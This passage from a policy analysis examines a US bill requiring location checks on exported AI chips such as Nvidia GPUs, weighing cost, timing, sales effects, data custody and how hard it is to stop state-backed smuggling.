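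The cost of location checks is one part of the dispute that someone could check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the checks need "minimal technical change", but CSET's description, "non-trivial", is better supported. Neither suggests a large cost for a company of Nvidia's size. To make cost the main objection, a critic would need to show that the expense falls on operators and BIS, and nobody appears to have published a good estimate for either.

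The two sides disagree less about timing than their statements suggest. The trade associations asked for years of further review, which the Action Fund called a delaying tactic. Avellar and Grunewald expect a timing system to take about a year, which matches the committee's new deadline. Nvidia's experience supports that estimate for operators who cooperate. It announced its software in December 2025 and made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds within 12 months. But the company had been working on the software before the announcement and has yet to publish an error rate. Such a system can be released within a year, but showing that it is accurate in every country that matters may take longer.

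That delay is less of a problem for the law than for the technology, because Commerce could begin with inspections and add timing checks later. The committee's version of the bill neither demands an untested technique, as some critics say, nor guarantees timing checks, as some supporters suggest.

The Action Fund is right that a software update can add location checks to old chips without new hardware, at least on the H100 and later Nvidia GPUs. But the bill seems to cover old chips only when they change hands or cross a border, and a smuggler who already has H100s in Shenzhen has no reason to install the update.

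Even if everyone accepted the same figures, they would still disagree about how tracking would affect sales. Two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, fear that it would make American chips harder to sell. The Action Fund replies that without tracking, the government must either restrict sales to any country with a smuggling problem, which pushes buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or keep sales open and accept the smuggling. With tracking, the Action Fund argues, the government could allow more sales to partners it trusts.

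This reply depends on Washington easing restrictions in return, which it has done little of so far. In November BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. The defence bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, whether or not anyone could track them. A Malaysian operator could reasonably conclude that tracking adds to the existing burdens instead of replacing them. BIS could change that conclusion by offering faster licences to operators whose chips pass their checks.

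The risk of lost sales is also smaller in the short run than the trade groups suggest. The Action Fund notes that China can't currently meet world demand for AI chips, so buyers who dislike tracking have few alternatives. The rule would also apply to AMD and Intel, so no American competitor could win customers by leaving the feature out. In five or ten years Chinese suppliers may have more to offer, and distrust of American chips could then cost their makers substantial revenue.

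Tech Policy Press raises the related objection that the bill is a unilateral measure in an area without clear multilateral standards, and that it comes just as American companies are agreeing to build data centres with Gulf sovereign funds. A Gulf government might accept location checks it had helped to design but reject the same checks if Congress imposed them, and technical tests cannot predict which it would do.

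The two sides also disagree about who should hold the data. The Action Fund says companies would report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That fits CSIS's account of the original bill better than the committee's text, which would require a report even after an unexplained failure to confirm a chip's location. If Commerce also kept the optional record of every exported chip, the government would hold much more data than the Action Fund's description implies. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers, which would protect customers from the chip maker but add another organisation that could leak the data.

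A customer worried about the US government will probably prefer Nvidia to hold the data, and one worried about Nvidia's commercial interests will prefer a third party. Who holds the data makes little difference to whether the check works, but it may determine how many foreign operators accept the check without resisting.

### From the easiest task to the hardest

"Can they do it?" gets a different answer for each of the tasks that people have in mind.

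| Task | Position in December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Check the country of a chip whose operator agrees | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | No published error rate |
| Make the check standard on every new chip | Nvidia requires it of neoclouds outside the US | Other buyers and other chip makers |
| Add the check to chips already sold | Software runs on several older generations | Owners have to install it |
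| Make the check withstand a state-backed owner | Nobody has shown that this works | Stolen keys and chips kept offline |

The first task is mostly done, although Nvidia still has to show how often its software gets the country right.

Making the check standard on new chips is harder than offering it to willing customers. The program is no more difficult to write, but a standard feature also has to work for buyers who didn't ask for it. Some of them run isolated networks, and others will object to sending anything to Nvidia. A vendor could overcome some reluctance by making a first check-in a condition of the warranty. AMD and Intel would need something comparable or would have to rely on inspections.

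Semiconductor Engineering describes an alternative that might suit operators who don't want to reveal a position. The machines in a data centre repeatedly check that the others are still there. This doesn't show where they are, but it would show if a server left the group, and a smuggler would have to move basically the whole group to avoid detection. The method is better at catching someone who removes a few racks than at catching a company that ships out an entire cluster, as prosecutors allege happened in the biggest cases. It could still be a useful addition, but its cost and precision would differ from those of a timing check, so a single legal standard for every site might be a mistake.

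Chips already sold come next, even though the program is largely the same. The vendor no longer has these chips, so it would have to find millions of owners and persuade them to install software. Some older chips may also lack a key secure enough to trust. The bill could help indirectly. If lawful buyers abroad could accept a used GPU only if it had a security mechanism, an unverified GPU would be worth less to them, though not to smugglers' customers, and its owner would have a reason to enrol it before selling.

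The last task is much harder than the other three. A state-backed laboratory could spend months on the kind of key extraction that Tee and Happel warn about, or avoid that work by disconnecting the chip.

The bill requires only what is practicable, so it doesn't require a solution to this last problem. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism can be valuable even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That seems right for commercial smugglers, who have to make a profit, but a government that badly wants 10,000 GPUs can tolerate a higher price.

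Constraining that kind of owner would require a chip that does not work without permission. The licensing bill that Foster plans for 2027 would mandate this. The requirement would limit a chip in a sealed building in Beijing without anyone needing to know the building existed. It would also require building remote control over customers' hardware into the chips, which Nvidia has promised its chips do not contain.
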